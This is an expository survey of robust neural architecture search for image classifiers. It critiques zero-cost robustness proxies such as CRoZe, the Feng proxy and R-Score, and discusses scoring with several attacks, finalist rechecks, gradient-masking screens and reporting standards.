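Researchers originally designed zero-cost proxies to predict clean accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues used 15 of them to train a model that predicts accuracy under attack. They found this harder than predicting clean accuracy, and no single proxy was enough to do it.

In 2023, Ha, Kim and Hwang, in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*, introduced CRoZe, a proxy designed for robustness. It compares two copies of an untrained network on one batch of images:

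1. The first copy keeps its random weights and receives the clean images.
2. The second copy's weights move a short way in the direction that increases the loss. FGSM then uses this copy to alter the images, and the copy receives the altered ones.
3. In each layer, CRoZe measures how similar the two copies' features are, how similar their gradients are, and how similar their weights would be after one training step.
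4. It multiplies the three similarities and adds up the products over all layers.

CRoZe is based on the idea that a robust network should extract the same features from an image and its altered version. If the two images also produce similar gradients, learning to classify one kind of image helps with the other. CRoZe runs one step of an attack but doesn't use the attack's success as the score. The vanishing loss gradients that make FGSM unreliable on trained networks are unlikely in an untrained network, because it has not become overconfident.

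To test CRoZe, Ha and colleagues adversarially trained 500 networks from NAS-Bench-201. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each score and the measured accuracy.

| Score | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.678 | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| GradNorm (size of the weight gradients) | 0.659 | 0.400 | 0.405 |
| CRoZe | 0.723 | 0.501 | 0.458 |

CRoZe is the best of the three, but simply counting parameters comes close, and CRoZe predicts clean accuracy much better than accuracy under AutoAttack.

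In the larger DARTS search space, Ha and colleagues used CRoZe to score 5,000 candidates in under five GPU-hours. After adversarial training, the network it selected had the highest average accuracy over five attacks, 55.94%, compared with 55.80% for the network from DrNAS, a search that ignores robustness. But the average is a poor summary, because each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy and the lowest bound is the informative one. Under AutoAttack, the CRoZe network kept 48.14% accuracy and the DrNAS network 52.40%. The CRoZe network had the higher average because it led by almost 13 points on one attack, though it trailed on the other four.

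### Deriving the proxy of Feng and colleagues

Feng and colleagues wanted a proxy that needs no adversarial images and has a theoretical justification. They started from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix with one entry for each pair of images:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x),\, \nabla_\theta f(x') \big\rangle .$$

A large entry means that a weight update made for image $x'$ also changes the output for $x$ a lot. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, $\lambda$, limits how slowly training can go. If $f_0$ is the untrained network and $f_t$ the network after training for time $t$, then

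$$\|y - f_t(x)\|^2 \le e^{-\lambda t}\,\|y - f_0(x)\|^2 .$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $t = 30$, at most 5% of the initial error remains. This form of the bound assumes an infinitely wide network, whose NTK doesn't change during training, so $\lambda$ can be computed from the initial weights.

Feng and colleagues then replaced the clean images $x$ with adversarial images $\hat x$:

$$\|y - f_t(\hat x)\|^2 \le e^{-\hat\lambda t}\,\|y - f_0(\hat x)\|^2 .$$

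A low value on the right should mean a low loss under attack, and so a robust network. This step treats the adversarial images as a fixed training set, but an attacker makes new images for the trained network, and these can differ from the ones that fooled it before training.

Both factors on the right still depend on adversarial images, and two substitutions remove them.

**The initial loss under attack.** Feng and colleagues replaced $\|y - f_0(\hat x)\|^2$ with the largest Hessian eigenvalue on clean images, which they estimated from the change in the gradient, as AdvRush does. This relies on the theorem by Zhao and colleagues, so the gradient has to point in the direction of greatest curvature. As evidence that it does, they cite the rise in alignment after adversarial fine-tuning, mentioned earlier, but that rise was measured in trained networks, and the proxy uses an untrained one.

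They replaced $-\hat\lambda$, the negated adversarial eigenvalue, with $+\lambda$, the eigenvalue for clean images. They assumed that the two eigenvalues move in opposite directions because of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

The second assumption is much the weaker. An adversarial image differs from the original by at most 8/255 per pixel value, so one would expect nearly the same NTK for both, and the natural substitute for $-\hat\lambda$ would be $-\lambda$. To justify the opposite sign, Feng and colleagues derive

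$$\hat\lambda = -\lambda + k + \xi,$$

where $k$ depends on the losses before and after training and ξ is whatever makes the two sides equal. This doesn't establish a negative relationship, because ξ can differ between architectures. With $k = 0.5$, the equation holds for $\lambda = \hat\lambda = 1$ (ξ = 1.5) and for $\lambda = \hat\lambda = 2$ (ξ = 3.5), where the two eigenvalues rise together.

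The trade-off they appeal to also concerns different ways of training one architecture, so it doesn't imply that architectures with high clean accuracy are less robust than others trained the same way. In NAS-RobBench-201, architectures with high clean accuracy are more robust.

Finally, they replaced the smallest eigenvalue with the average entry of the NTK, which takes less computation. The full score is

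$$R = -\exp\!\left(\frac{t}{MN^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f_0(x_i)}{\partial\theta_m}\Big(\frac{\partial f_0(x_j)}{\partial\theta_m}\Big)^{\!\top}\right) \times \left\| \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz^*) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h} \right\| ,$$

with $M = 11$ layers, $N = 25$ images and 50 sampled weights per layer. The minus sign makes a higher score better.

The matrix's average entry and its smallest eigenvalue can move in opposite directions. For two images, the matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1.9 elsewhere has an average entry of 1.95 and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.1. Changing the 1.9s to 0 lowers the average to 1 and raises the smallest eigenvalue to 2.

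After this many substitutions, $R$ is no longer an upper bound on anything. Its value as a score depends on the tests.

### How well the proxy predicts accuracy under attack

Feng and colleagues first compared their score with Jung and colleagues' published results for clean-trained networks. At a budget of 0.1/255, Kendall's τ was 0.38 for all four attacks. As the attacks grew stronger, τ rose to about 0.47 under FGSM, declined under PGD, and fell to around zero under APGD and Square. Again, a predictor of clean accuracy would produce this pattern. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to the floor effect and conclude that clean-trained networks are unsuitable for testing the score.

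They therefore built Tiny-RobustBench, a set of 223 networks sampled from the DARTS search space. Each had 105 epochs of adversarial training with seven-step PGD at 8/255. On this set, their proxy reached a τ of 0.33, compared with 0.23 for the best of six older proxies.

Another older proxy, MGM, is the average NTK entry, and its τ was −0.29. Reversing its ranking would give a τ of 0.29, nearly as good as the full formula's. The negative τ also shows that the doubtful sign in the second substitution works for this set of networks, whatever the reason.

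A τ of 0.33 means that the proxy orders about two in three pairs correctly, compared with one in two for guessing. If scores and accuracies follow a joint normal distribution, τ = 0.33 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of $\sin(0.33\pi/2) \approx 0.50$. By the earlier formula, choosing the top scorer out of 1,000 candidates then gains about 0.50 × 3.24 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations over a random choice. Measuring 11 random candidates perfectly and keeping the best would gain about as much, but would require adversarially training 11 networks. The proxy scored all 1,000 candidates in 0.017 GPU-days, or about 25 minutes.

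Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random designs from the DARTS space, took the one with the highest robustness score and trained it adversarially. It kept 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, the best result in their comparison. AdvRush, which they did not include, had reached 50.05% with a similar training recipe, though its search took about 0.7 GPU-days.

The 49.97% comes from a single run. Feng and colleagues say papers in this field usually report their best architecture. When they repeated the search twice, the selected architectures averaged 82.90% clean accuracy and 51.98% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 85.60% and 52.75% for the published one. Architectures selected with NASWOT, a proxy for clean accuracy, averaged 51.53% under PGD-20 with a standard deviation of 0.89. So there is only weak evidence that the robust proxy finds more robust networks than an ordinary one.

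### The bias against skip connections

Feng and colleagues examined the 100 highest-scoring designs out of 1,000. Most had no skip connections, and the number of designs fell steeply as skip connections increased. The researchers acknowledge that the proxy may be inaccurate for these designs, because networks without skip connections are often hard to train. Gradients shrink as they pass back through many layers, and a skip connection gives them a shorter route.

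A likely explanation is that skip connections tend to keep gradients large, which raises the NTK entries, and the proxy's formula penalises large entries. So the second substitution may lower an architecture's score for a property that helps it train.

The bias didn't undermine the published result, since the winning cell on CIFAR-10 contains two skip connections. But a more thorough search for high scores would probably move towards designs without skip connections.

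Other proxies are also biased. Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, evaluated 13 proxies on 28 tasks and found biases toward properties such as cell size. Correcting for these biases could improve the proxies. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InTrain*, argue that existing proxies fail to capture trainability, and propose one that measures how well gradients are preserved across the network's depth. Their proxy is for ordinary architecture search, so it could complement a robustness score but not replace it.

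### The R-Score

*TRNAS* (2025) introduces the R-Score, which also uses only a network's initial weights. It combines measures of how the network's activations respond to small local changes and how consistent its features are. The search that uses it also favours compact networks and takes about 0.02 GPU-days.

According to *TRNAS*, CRoZe and the Feng proxy give identical scores to some architectures whose robustness clearly differs. The exponential in the Feng proxy is a probable cause of its identical scores. With $t$ set to five million, the exponential exceeds the largest single-precision number when the average NTK entry is above about 0.00002, so all such candidates would get the same score.

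The same paper compares the three proxies on NAS-RobBench-201, with attacks at 8/255.

| Search guided by | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRoZe | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Feng proxy | 51.9 | 47.0 |
| R-Score | 53.5 | 48.1 |
| Best network | 53.5 | 48.1 |

The R-Score search found the best network in the space. The Feng proxy did about as well as random search guided by PGD. The 42.7% for CRoZe may be a misprint, because another network in the same comparison has 51.3% under FGSM and 46.7% under PGD, and results under the two attacks are close throughout this benchmark.

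The R-Score also has stronger statistical support than its rivals. Over 20 repeated searches in the DARTS space, the selected architectures averaged 52.96% accuracy under PGD-20, with a standard deviation of 0.38. That average is slightly higher than the Feng proxy's best single result.

### Can a search exploit a score that runs no attack?

A zero-cost proxy doesn't use trained weights, so a network can't score well by defeating FGSM through some accident of training. Catastrophic overfitting can't affect the score either, and there is no floor at which all candidates score zero.

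A score that runs no attack still depends on attacks indirectly, because researchers choose which formula to publish, and with which settings, by checking how well it predicts accuracy under attack. Feng and colleagues tested values of $t$ and $h$ on Tiny-RobustBench, the same 223 networks on which they report the correlation of τ = 0.33. Reusing the networks had little effect in this case. τ stayed between 0.26 and 0.34 over a 10,000-fold range of $t$, and their default wasn't the best value.

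Changing $h$ left τ the same to two decimals, but it could change which network ranked first. The top-ranked network had 42.93% accuracy under seven-step PGD with $h = 50$, while a different network came first with $h = 5$ and had 41.90%. The default of 50 is also a strange setting for a measure of local curvature. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it moves each of them by about 0.9, which makes the image unrecognisable.

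The earlier selection argument applies to these scores as much as to attacks, and the scores have larger errors. After adversarial training, FGSM ranks the NAS-Bench-201 networks almost exactly as PGD does, whereas the best zero-cost proxies rank a third of all pairs in the wrong order on Tiny-RobustBench.

Some evidence suggests that moderate optimisation is safe. When Feng and colleagues used their proxy as the reward in a reinforcement-learning search, the selected architecture kept 53.23% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly more than the one selected from 1,000 random designs. But the search took only 0.027 GPU-days, so it can't have scored many more than 1,000 candidates. In another test, they added noise to one of the convolutions to make it harmful, and selection by the proxy then mostly avoided that convolution.

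An attack can overstate a network's robustness even if the search that selected the network avoided attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the adversarially trained R-Score network kept 42.54% accuracy under FGSM but only 18.48% under PGD-20. The Feng proxy's network showed a similar drop in the earlier comparison. FGSM overstates both networks' robustness by at least 17 points, although neither search used it to count wrong answers.

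## Scoring with several attacks and rechecking the finalists

After adversarial training, scores computed without an attack misrank more candidates than FGSM scores do. But a search that uses FGSM alone can still pick a network like ABanditNAS-10, which came last under AutoAttack. Running more than one attack, either on every candidate or only on the best ones, can guard against this.

### Averaging attacks or counting survivors

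Suppose a search tests a candidate on ten images. One attack fools the candidate on four of them, and another fools it on four others. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the average is also 60%. But the candidate withstands both attacks on only two images, so the joint accuracy is 20%. A real attacker can try both attacks on every image, which makes the joint figure the better estimate of robust accuracy.

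Athalye and colleagues recommend the joint count. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the network classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then, over $N$ images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x c_a(x).$$

The left side is the joint accuracy and the right side is the accuracy under the single most successful attack. The average over attacks is at least as high as either. All three are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the joint accuracy is the tightest.

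Averaging can also reverse a ranking. In this example, each candidate again faces two attacks on ten images.

| Candidate | Fooled by attack 1 | Fooled by attack 2 | Fooled by both | Average accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | 4 | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| V | 3 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 40% |

V has the higher average, but an attacker who uses both methods fools it on six images and U on only four.

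Averaging accuracy under FGSM and PGD-20 wouldn't have exposed ABanditNAS-10's weakness either, because its average is 65.9%, compared with 59.2% for the ARNAS network. Joint accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under both attacks, can't exceed its accuracy under PGD-20, which is 50.5% for ABanditNAS-10 and 55.9% for ARNAS. FGSM rarely succeeds on an image where PGD-20 fails, so the joint accuracies are probably close to those limits, which would rank ARNAS higher.

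Joint scoring also takes less computation than averaging, because the search can skip an image once any attack has succeeded on it. Running FGSM on 1,000 images takes 1,000 gradient passes. If 550 images survive, running PGD-20 on them takes another 11,000, for a total of 12,000. Averaging requires running both attacks on every image, which takes 21,000 passes.

Adding attacks helps little if they all fail for the same reason. FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of the loss, so both fail on a network whose gradients have vanished. A short run of Square, or a set of adversarial images made on another network, would add more information than a third gradient attack. But on clean-trained candidates at 8/255, a joint score worsens the floor effect because it can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack.

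### Several perturbation budgets

In *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness*, Cheng, Li and colleagues observed that most robust searches use a single small attack budget. They searched with several budgets at once and called the resulting networks WsrNets. They measured success by the average accuracy under attack at budgets of 0.03, 0.10, 0.17 and 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest budget is close to the usual 8/255.

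Averaging makes more sense for budgets than for attacks. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so an image that is safe at 0.25, the largest of the four budgets, is safe at all of them, and the joint accuracy would equal the accuracy at 0.25. In the average, each image contributes the fraction of budgets at which it is safe, which roughly measures how large a change it takes to fool the network.

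The table shows the networks that the searches found, all trained with TRADES. In the last two searches, a small neural network estimated some of the perturbations.

| Budgets used in the search | Accuracy at 0.03 (%) | At 0.10 (%) | At 0.25 (%) | Average of four (%) | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 21.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 8.7 | 22.1 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 46.3 | 20.1 | 9.4 | 22.9 | 5.2 |
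| 6, of which 3 estimated | 45.9 | 20.0 | 9.4 | 22.4 | 3.6 |
| 11, of which 8 estimated | 47.5 | 22.1 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 4.0 |

Going from one budget to six raised the average by 1.2 points and doubled the search time. To reduce that time, the estimator takes the image and the perturbations that PGD found at three budgets and predicts a perturbation for another budget. On seven test networks, real attacks lowered average accuracy from 73.0% to 38.7%, while the estimator's perturbations lowered it to 43.6%. The estimated attacks are therefore somewhat weak and could distort the ranking if they are weaker on some candidates than on others.

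The evidence that more budgets lead to better architectures is weak. Cheng and colleagues list one network per search, and training settings had a larger effect than the number of budgets. One of their architectures, trained with PGD under two different settings, averaged 24.8% with one and 27.9% with the other.

Their results do show that the ranking of two networks can depend on the budget. At a budget of 0.03, RobNet-large, from the search by Guo and colleagues, kept 49.4% accuracy, one point more than the best-performing WsrNet. At 0.10 it kept 3.1%, compared with 27.2% for the WsrNet. Part of this difference may again come from training, since Cheng and colleagues tuned the settings for their own network.

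A designer who only cares about 8/255 gains little from the wider range. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a WsrNet can be one or two points behind the best networks at 0.03 (about 8/255). In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, WsrNet ranked eighth of nine under AutoAttack.

### Several kinds of change

An attacker can do more than make small changes to each pixel value. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) scores candidates by averaging clean accuracy and accuracy under 11 attacks. Five of the attacks change the image's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast or rotation. Another five make small pixel changes, limited either per pixel value or by Euclidean distance. The last combines the five image transformations with PGD.

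After 50 epochs of standard training, the selected network had an average accuracy of 71.75% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under the composite attack was only 12.5%, so it classifies at most 12.5% of images correctly under every one of the 11 attacks. The average is high because half of the 12 accuracies in it are for clean images and images altered by a single transformation, on which the network scored 80% to 92%.

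In this comparison of 11 networks, the same network ranks first on both average accuracy and accuracy under the composite attack, although its lead is small. The runner-up averaged 71.36% and scored 11.4% under the composite attack. The accuracies under the pixel attacks are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests that each was measured on 500 test images and has a standard error of about two points.

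One of the two shortcuts Sun and colleagues used was to group attacks that rank networks similarly and run only one from each group. They grouped attacks whose results on five networks had a correlation above about 0.7. Five networks are too few for this, because two unrelated attacks would put them in the same order, or in orders that differ by one pair, 5 times in 120. Among 66 pairs of measurements, chance alone would produce two or three such matches.

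The other shortcut was a small neural network that predicts a candidate's average score from its architecture. The researchers first trained it on 200 candidates tested on 100 images each, then corrected it during the search with a few candidates per generation tested on 5,000 images.

| Search | GPU-days | Average of 12 accuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks on every candidate | 2.5 | 71.51 |
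| Merged attacks | 1.5 | 71.38 |
| Merged attacks and predictor | 0.5 | 71.75 |

The shortcuts cut the search time by 80% with no visible loss, though again with one network per search.

Averaging accuracy over several attacks can hide how much lower it is under the worst one, even for networks with adversarial training. Talluri tested ten published networks with attacks limited by three measures of distance. Accuracy averaged over the three was 12.3 points lower than under the usual per-pixel limit, and accuracy under the worst of them was 23.5 points lower.

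### A fast attack for all, a slow one for the finalists

A search can also reserve the slow attack for candidates that might win. Suppose it has 1,000 candidates and 1,000 images:

1. Run FGSM on all the candidates, which takes 1 million gradient passes.
2. Keep the 50 with the highest accuracy.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD on those 50, which takes 50 × 1,000 × 100 = 5 million passes.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest accuracy under the 100-step attack.

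The total is 6 million passes, compared with 20 million for PGD-20 on every candidate, and the final choice rests on a longer attack.

With this procedure, FGSM only has to rank the best candidate in the top 5%, rather than first. Under the normal model described earlier, if the correlation between score and robust accuracy is 0.89, the most robust of 1,000 candidates has more than a 99% chance of making the shortlist. The chance falls to about half if the correlation is 0.50, which is about what the best zero-cost proxies achieve.

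Staged scoring also solves the earlier problem of five bad candidates in a thousand, if the longer attack succeeds against them. The five rank highest under FGSM, but the shortlist also includes 45 sound candidates, and the five drop to the bottom when rescored with PGD.

The procedure fails when there are too many masked candidates, meaning candidates that score well only because their gradients mislead FGSM. If 30 of them top the ranking, only 20 places on the shortlist remain for sound candidates, and if 50 or more do, none remain. The recheck would then show that every finalist is bad, but it couldn't recover the sound candidates that FGSM scoring had excluded. An evolutionary search could produce that many masked candidates from a single masked ancestor.

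Rechecking during the search, for example every few generations, would remove masked candidates before they spread. A designer can also reserve some of the 50 places for candidates chosen another way, such as by a short run of Square.

Rechecking can also fail if the new attack has the same weakness as the one used for scoring. If a candidate's gradients are zero, 100 steps of PGD do no better than one. AutoAttack is safer because it includes Square, which doesn't use gradients, but on five finalists and 1,000 images it could take 9.5 million gradient passes and 25 million queries, more than both earlier stages combined.

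### Rechecking on more images

Published searches with two levels of measurement often improve something other than the attack at the second level, so their rechecks can't correct for a weak attack. Sun and colleagues call their 100-image test "low-fidelity" and their 5,000-image test "high-fidelity", but both use the same attacks. The bi-fidelity search by Liu and colleagues rechecks its finalists with FGSM, which they chose over seven-step PGD because it made the evaluation about eight times faster.

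A stronger recheck would have taken far less computation than training the finalists. The two versions of the search returned 134 candidates in all, and running PGD-20 on them with the full 10,000 validation images would take about 27 million gradient passes. Adversarially training a single finalist took 44 million, and Liu and colleagues trained 16.

FGSM can rank a shortlist poorly. Among the 16 trained finalists, the correlation between published accuracies under FGSM and under 100-step PGD is only about 0.45, compared with 0.998 across the whole NAS-RobBench-201 space, which includes many weak networks. One finalist was 0.2 points below the best under FGSM but ranked last under PGD.

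The misranking did little harm, because all 16 finalists had between 51.6% and 52.7% accuracy under 100-step PGD. The finalist with the highest FGSM accuracy was 0.3 points behind the best, less than the variation that retraining usually causes. A recheck matters more when the finalists' gaps differ by tens of points, as they did for ABanditNAS-10.

### Screening without a full attack

Talluri's Auto-ART, a 2026 program for testing robustness, screens networks before attacking them. Its Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI) looks at the last layer of features before the classification. It computes the average feature vector of each class, the average distance between these class centres ($d_{\text{inter}}$), and the average distance from an image to its own class centre ($d_{\text{intra}}$):

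$$\text{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{inter}} - d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}} ,$$

with negative values set to zero. If the class centres are 10 apart and images lie 4 from their own centre, the index is 0.6.

On ten published CIFAR-10 networks, Talluri reports a Kendall's τ of 0.82 between RDI and AutoAttack. The individual results give a higher τ of about 0.87, because the two methods rank only 3 of the 45 pairs of networks differently. RDI took about 12 GPU-seconds per network, compared with the roughly 360 Talluri gives for AutoAttack.

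For a search, the relevant alternative to RDI is FGSM, which also takes seconds. On 500 images, RDI needs 500 forward passes and FGSM needs about 500 gradient passes. When Feng and colleagues compared nine networks, FGSM and AutoAttack ordered 3 of the 36 pairs differently (τ = 0.83). RDI has therefore not been shown to rank networks better than FGSM, though it has the advantage of not depending on gradients.

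Ten networks are also a small and unusual sample. They differ in training method, and their accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 43% to 71%, whereas candidates in a search share one training method and can be much closer in accuracy. RDI could also overrate candidates trained only on clean images, because this training usually separates the classes well on clean images, which raises RDI, even though small changes to the images still fool the networks.

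Auto-ART also screens for gradient masking, using three signals:

- the average length of the loss gradient
- the difference in success between attacks with and without access to the weights
- how much the gradient changes when the program adds noise to the image

It flags a network if at least two signals exceed their thresholds. Talluri reports that this caught 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, but he chose the gradient threshold using the same 12. The gradient signal also triggers only when gradients are large, so it would miss the vanishing gradients that made PGD fail on the ballot networks.

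A filter like this is better for deciding which candidates need another attack than for rejecting them. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 candidates mask their gradients, and that the filter catches 92% of masked candidates but also flags 10% of sound ones. It would flag about 104 candidates, 99 of them sound. It would also have about a one in three chance of missing at least one masked candidate, which could still win the search.

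Comparing two attacks on the same candidate is a simple filter that takes little extra computation. Testing 50 finalists on 1,000 stored adversarial images takes 50,000 forward passes. Adversarial images made on ARNAS fooled ABanditNAS-10 more often than FGSM did, and a similar result for a finalist would be reason enough to run Square or AutoAttack on it.

### An attack that never guides the search

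Measuring robustness to only one attack can't show whether the search is fitting the architecture to that attack. The program therefore also runs a held-out attack on the leading candidate from time to time and records the result, but never uses the result to score, select or discard candidates.

Suppose a search uses FGSM and holds out Square:

| Generation | Under FGSM (%) | Under Square (%) | Difference |
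|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| 40 | 55 | 51 | 4 |
| 70 | 59 | 51 | 8 |
| 100 | 66 | 43 | 23 |

Up to generation 40, the candidates improve under both attacks. Between generations 40 and 70, they improve only under FGSM. After that, either the search is losing real robustness as it gains resistance to FGSM, or it has found a candidate that masks its gradients.

If accuracy under the held-out attack falls or stops rising, that is a clearer warning than a widening difference between attacks. In NAS-RobBench-201, the difference between FGSM and PGD-20 accuracy was larger for the more robust networks, so a widening difference isn't always a bad sign.

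The held-out attack should work differently from the one that guides the search. PGD-20 would reveal catastrophic overfitting to FGSM, but neither attack would reveal vanishing gradients. The held-out attack also needs its own images, or the comparison will mix overfitting to the attack with overfitting to the images.

The designer of this search would naturally want to go back to generation 40 or 70. That may be the right decision, but Square is then no longer fully held out. If the designer picks the generation with the highest accuracy under Square, that accuracy tends to be too high, like any winning score. Choosing between two generations does little damage, but choosing among hundreds of candidates makes Square part of the score, and the final result then needs another attack. Athalye and colleagues similarly compare a final attack designed for the finished defence to a test set, and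 say the attack has to account for any later change to the defence.

*A3D* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform that searches for attacks as well as architectures. It varies an attack's method, loss, number of steps and number of restarts to find a combination that quickly reduces a network's accuracy to a low level. The platform can then use that attack to score candidates in the next architecture search, and use the resulting architectures as targets in the next attack search. A candidate is therefore less likely to win just because one fixed attack fails against it. However, an attack used in the search no longer provides independent evidence of robustness, so the finished network still needs to be tested with an attack that the search didn't use.

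### When AutoAttack is not enough

AutoAttack works well on ordinary convolutional networks, but it is a fixed set of attacks. Evaluating some networks requires an adaptive attack, which a person designs with full knowledge of how the network works.

By 2020, designers were running some adaptive test on nearly all new defences, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied thirteen such defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one without needing new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

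One of the thirteen replaces the usual activation function with "k-winners-take-all", which keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, the layer turns (3.0, 2.9, 1.0) into (3.0, 0, 0). If a small change to the image raises the second value to 3.1, the output jumps to (0, 3.1, 0). The gradient before the jump doesn't reflect it, so an attack that follows gradients gets almost no useful information. A search over activation functions might include this option, and would probably favour it if candidates were scored with FGSM.

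To attack a network that behaves randomly, the attacker has to average the gradient over many runs. With 20 runs, each attack step takes 20 gradient passes. Talluri cites 2025 work on defences that add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model. The defences' apparent robustness collapsed once the attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random runs.

Networks that adapt to their input cause a similar problem. Wang (2026) replaces a network's last layer with one that compares the image's features to a typical feature vector for each class, in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. The layer recomputes part of these vectors for every batch, using the network's predictions. A tiny change to an image can flip a prediction and shift the vectors abruptly, so the gradient from one attack step is a poor guide for the next.

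Wang therefore attacks two smoother substitutes and tests the resulting images on the real network. One substitute keeps the network's original last layer, and the other uses probabilities in place of hard predictions. He also runs Square on the real network and reports the lowest accuracy across the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the new layer raised this accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% for one network and from 58.0% to 63.6% for another. These gains are provisional, because the defence's designer also designed the attacks, and counting only images that the network classifies correctly under every attack could lower the figures.

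Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. If so, a search can't use them to score candidates, and only the winner or a few finalists can be tested with one. Language models may change this. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best AI agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code, while a stronger model reached 21% on the real code. These results are old for such a fast-moving field, so current models would probably do better.

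The simplest precaution is to keep such components out of the search space unless someone is prepared to design an attack for them. This excludes some potentially useful designs, but AutoAttack is a reasonable final test for the rest.

### What a paper on robust search should report

Readers can judge a claim of robustness only if they know how the search scored its candidates and how much choosing it did. A paper should give:

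- **The scoring attack in full.** This means the budget and how the attack measures it, the number and size of steps, the loss, the restarts and the number of images. The paper should also state whether accuracy under attack covers all images or only those the network classified correctly beforehand.
- **The amount of selection.** This means the number of candidates scored and any use of another attack to choose among finalists.
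- **The winner's accuracy under AutoAttack**, on images that the search never used. Liu and colleagues, for example, stop at 100 steps of PGD, which leaves open whether a gradient-free attack would do better.
- **AutoAttack results for other candidates**, including the runners-up and a random sample. The random sample shows whether the score ranks the search space correctly, and the runners-up show whether it still works where the search makes its choice.
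- **Joint accuracy whenever there are several attacks**, next to the result for each one. An average alone can hide an attack that nearly always succeeds.
- **Repeated searches and repeated training**, with the spread of results. The comparison should include random search and a search guided by clean accuracy, trained with the same settings, because otherwise a better training recipe can pass for a better architecture.
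- **Checks for gradient masking**, such as Square and a very large budget, and an adaptive attack if the network contains anything random, discontinuous or dependent on other images in the batch.

Publishing the trained weights matters as much as any of these figures, because it lets other people try attacks the designers didn't think of.
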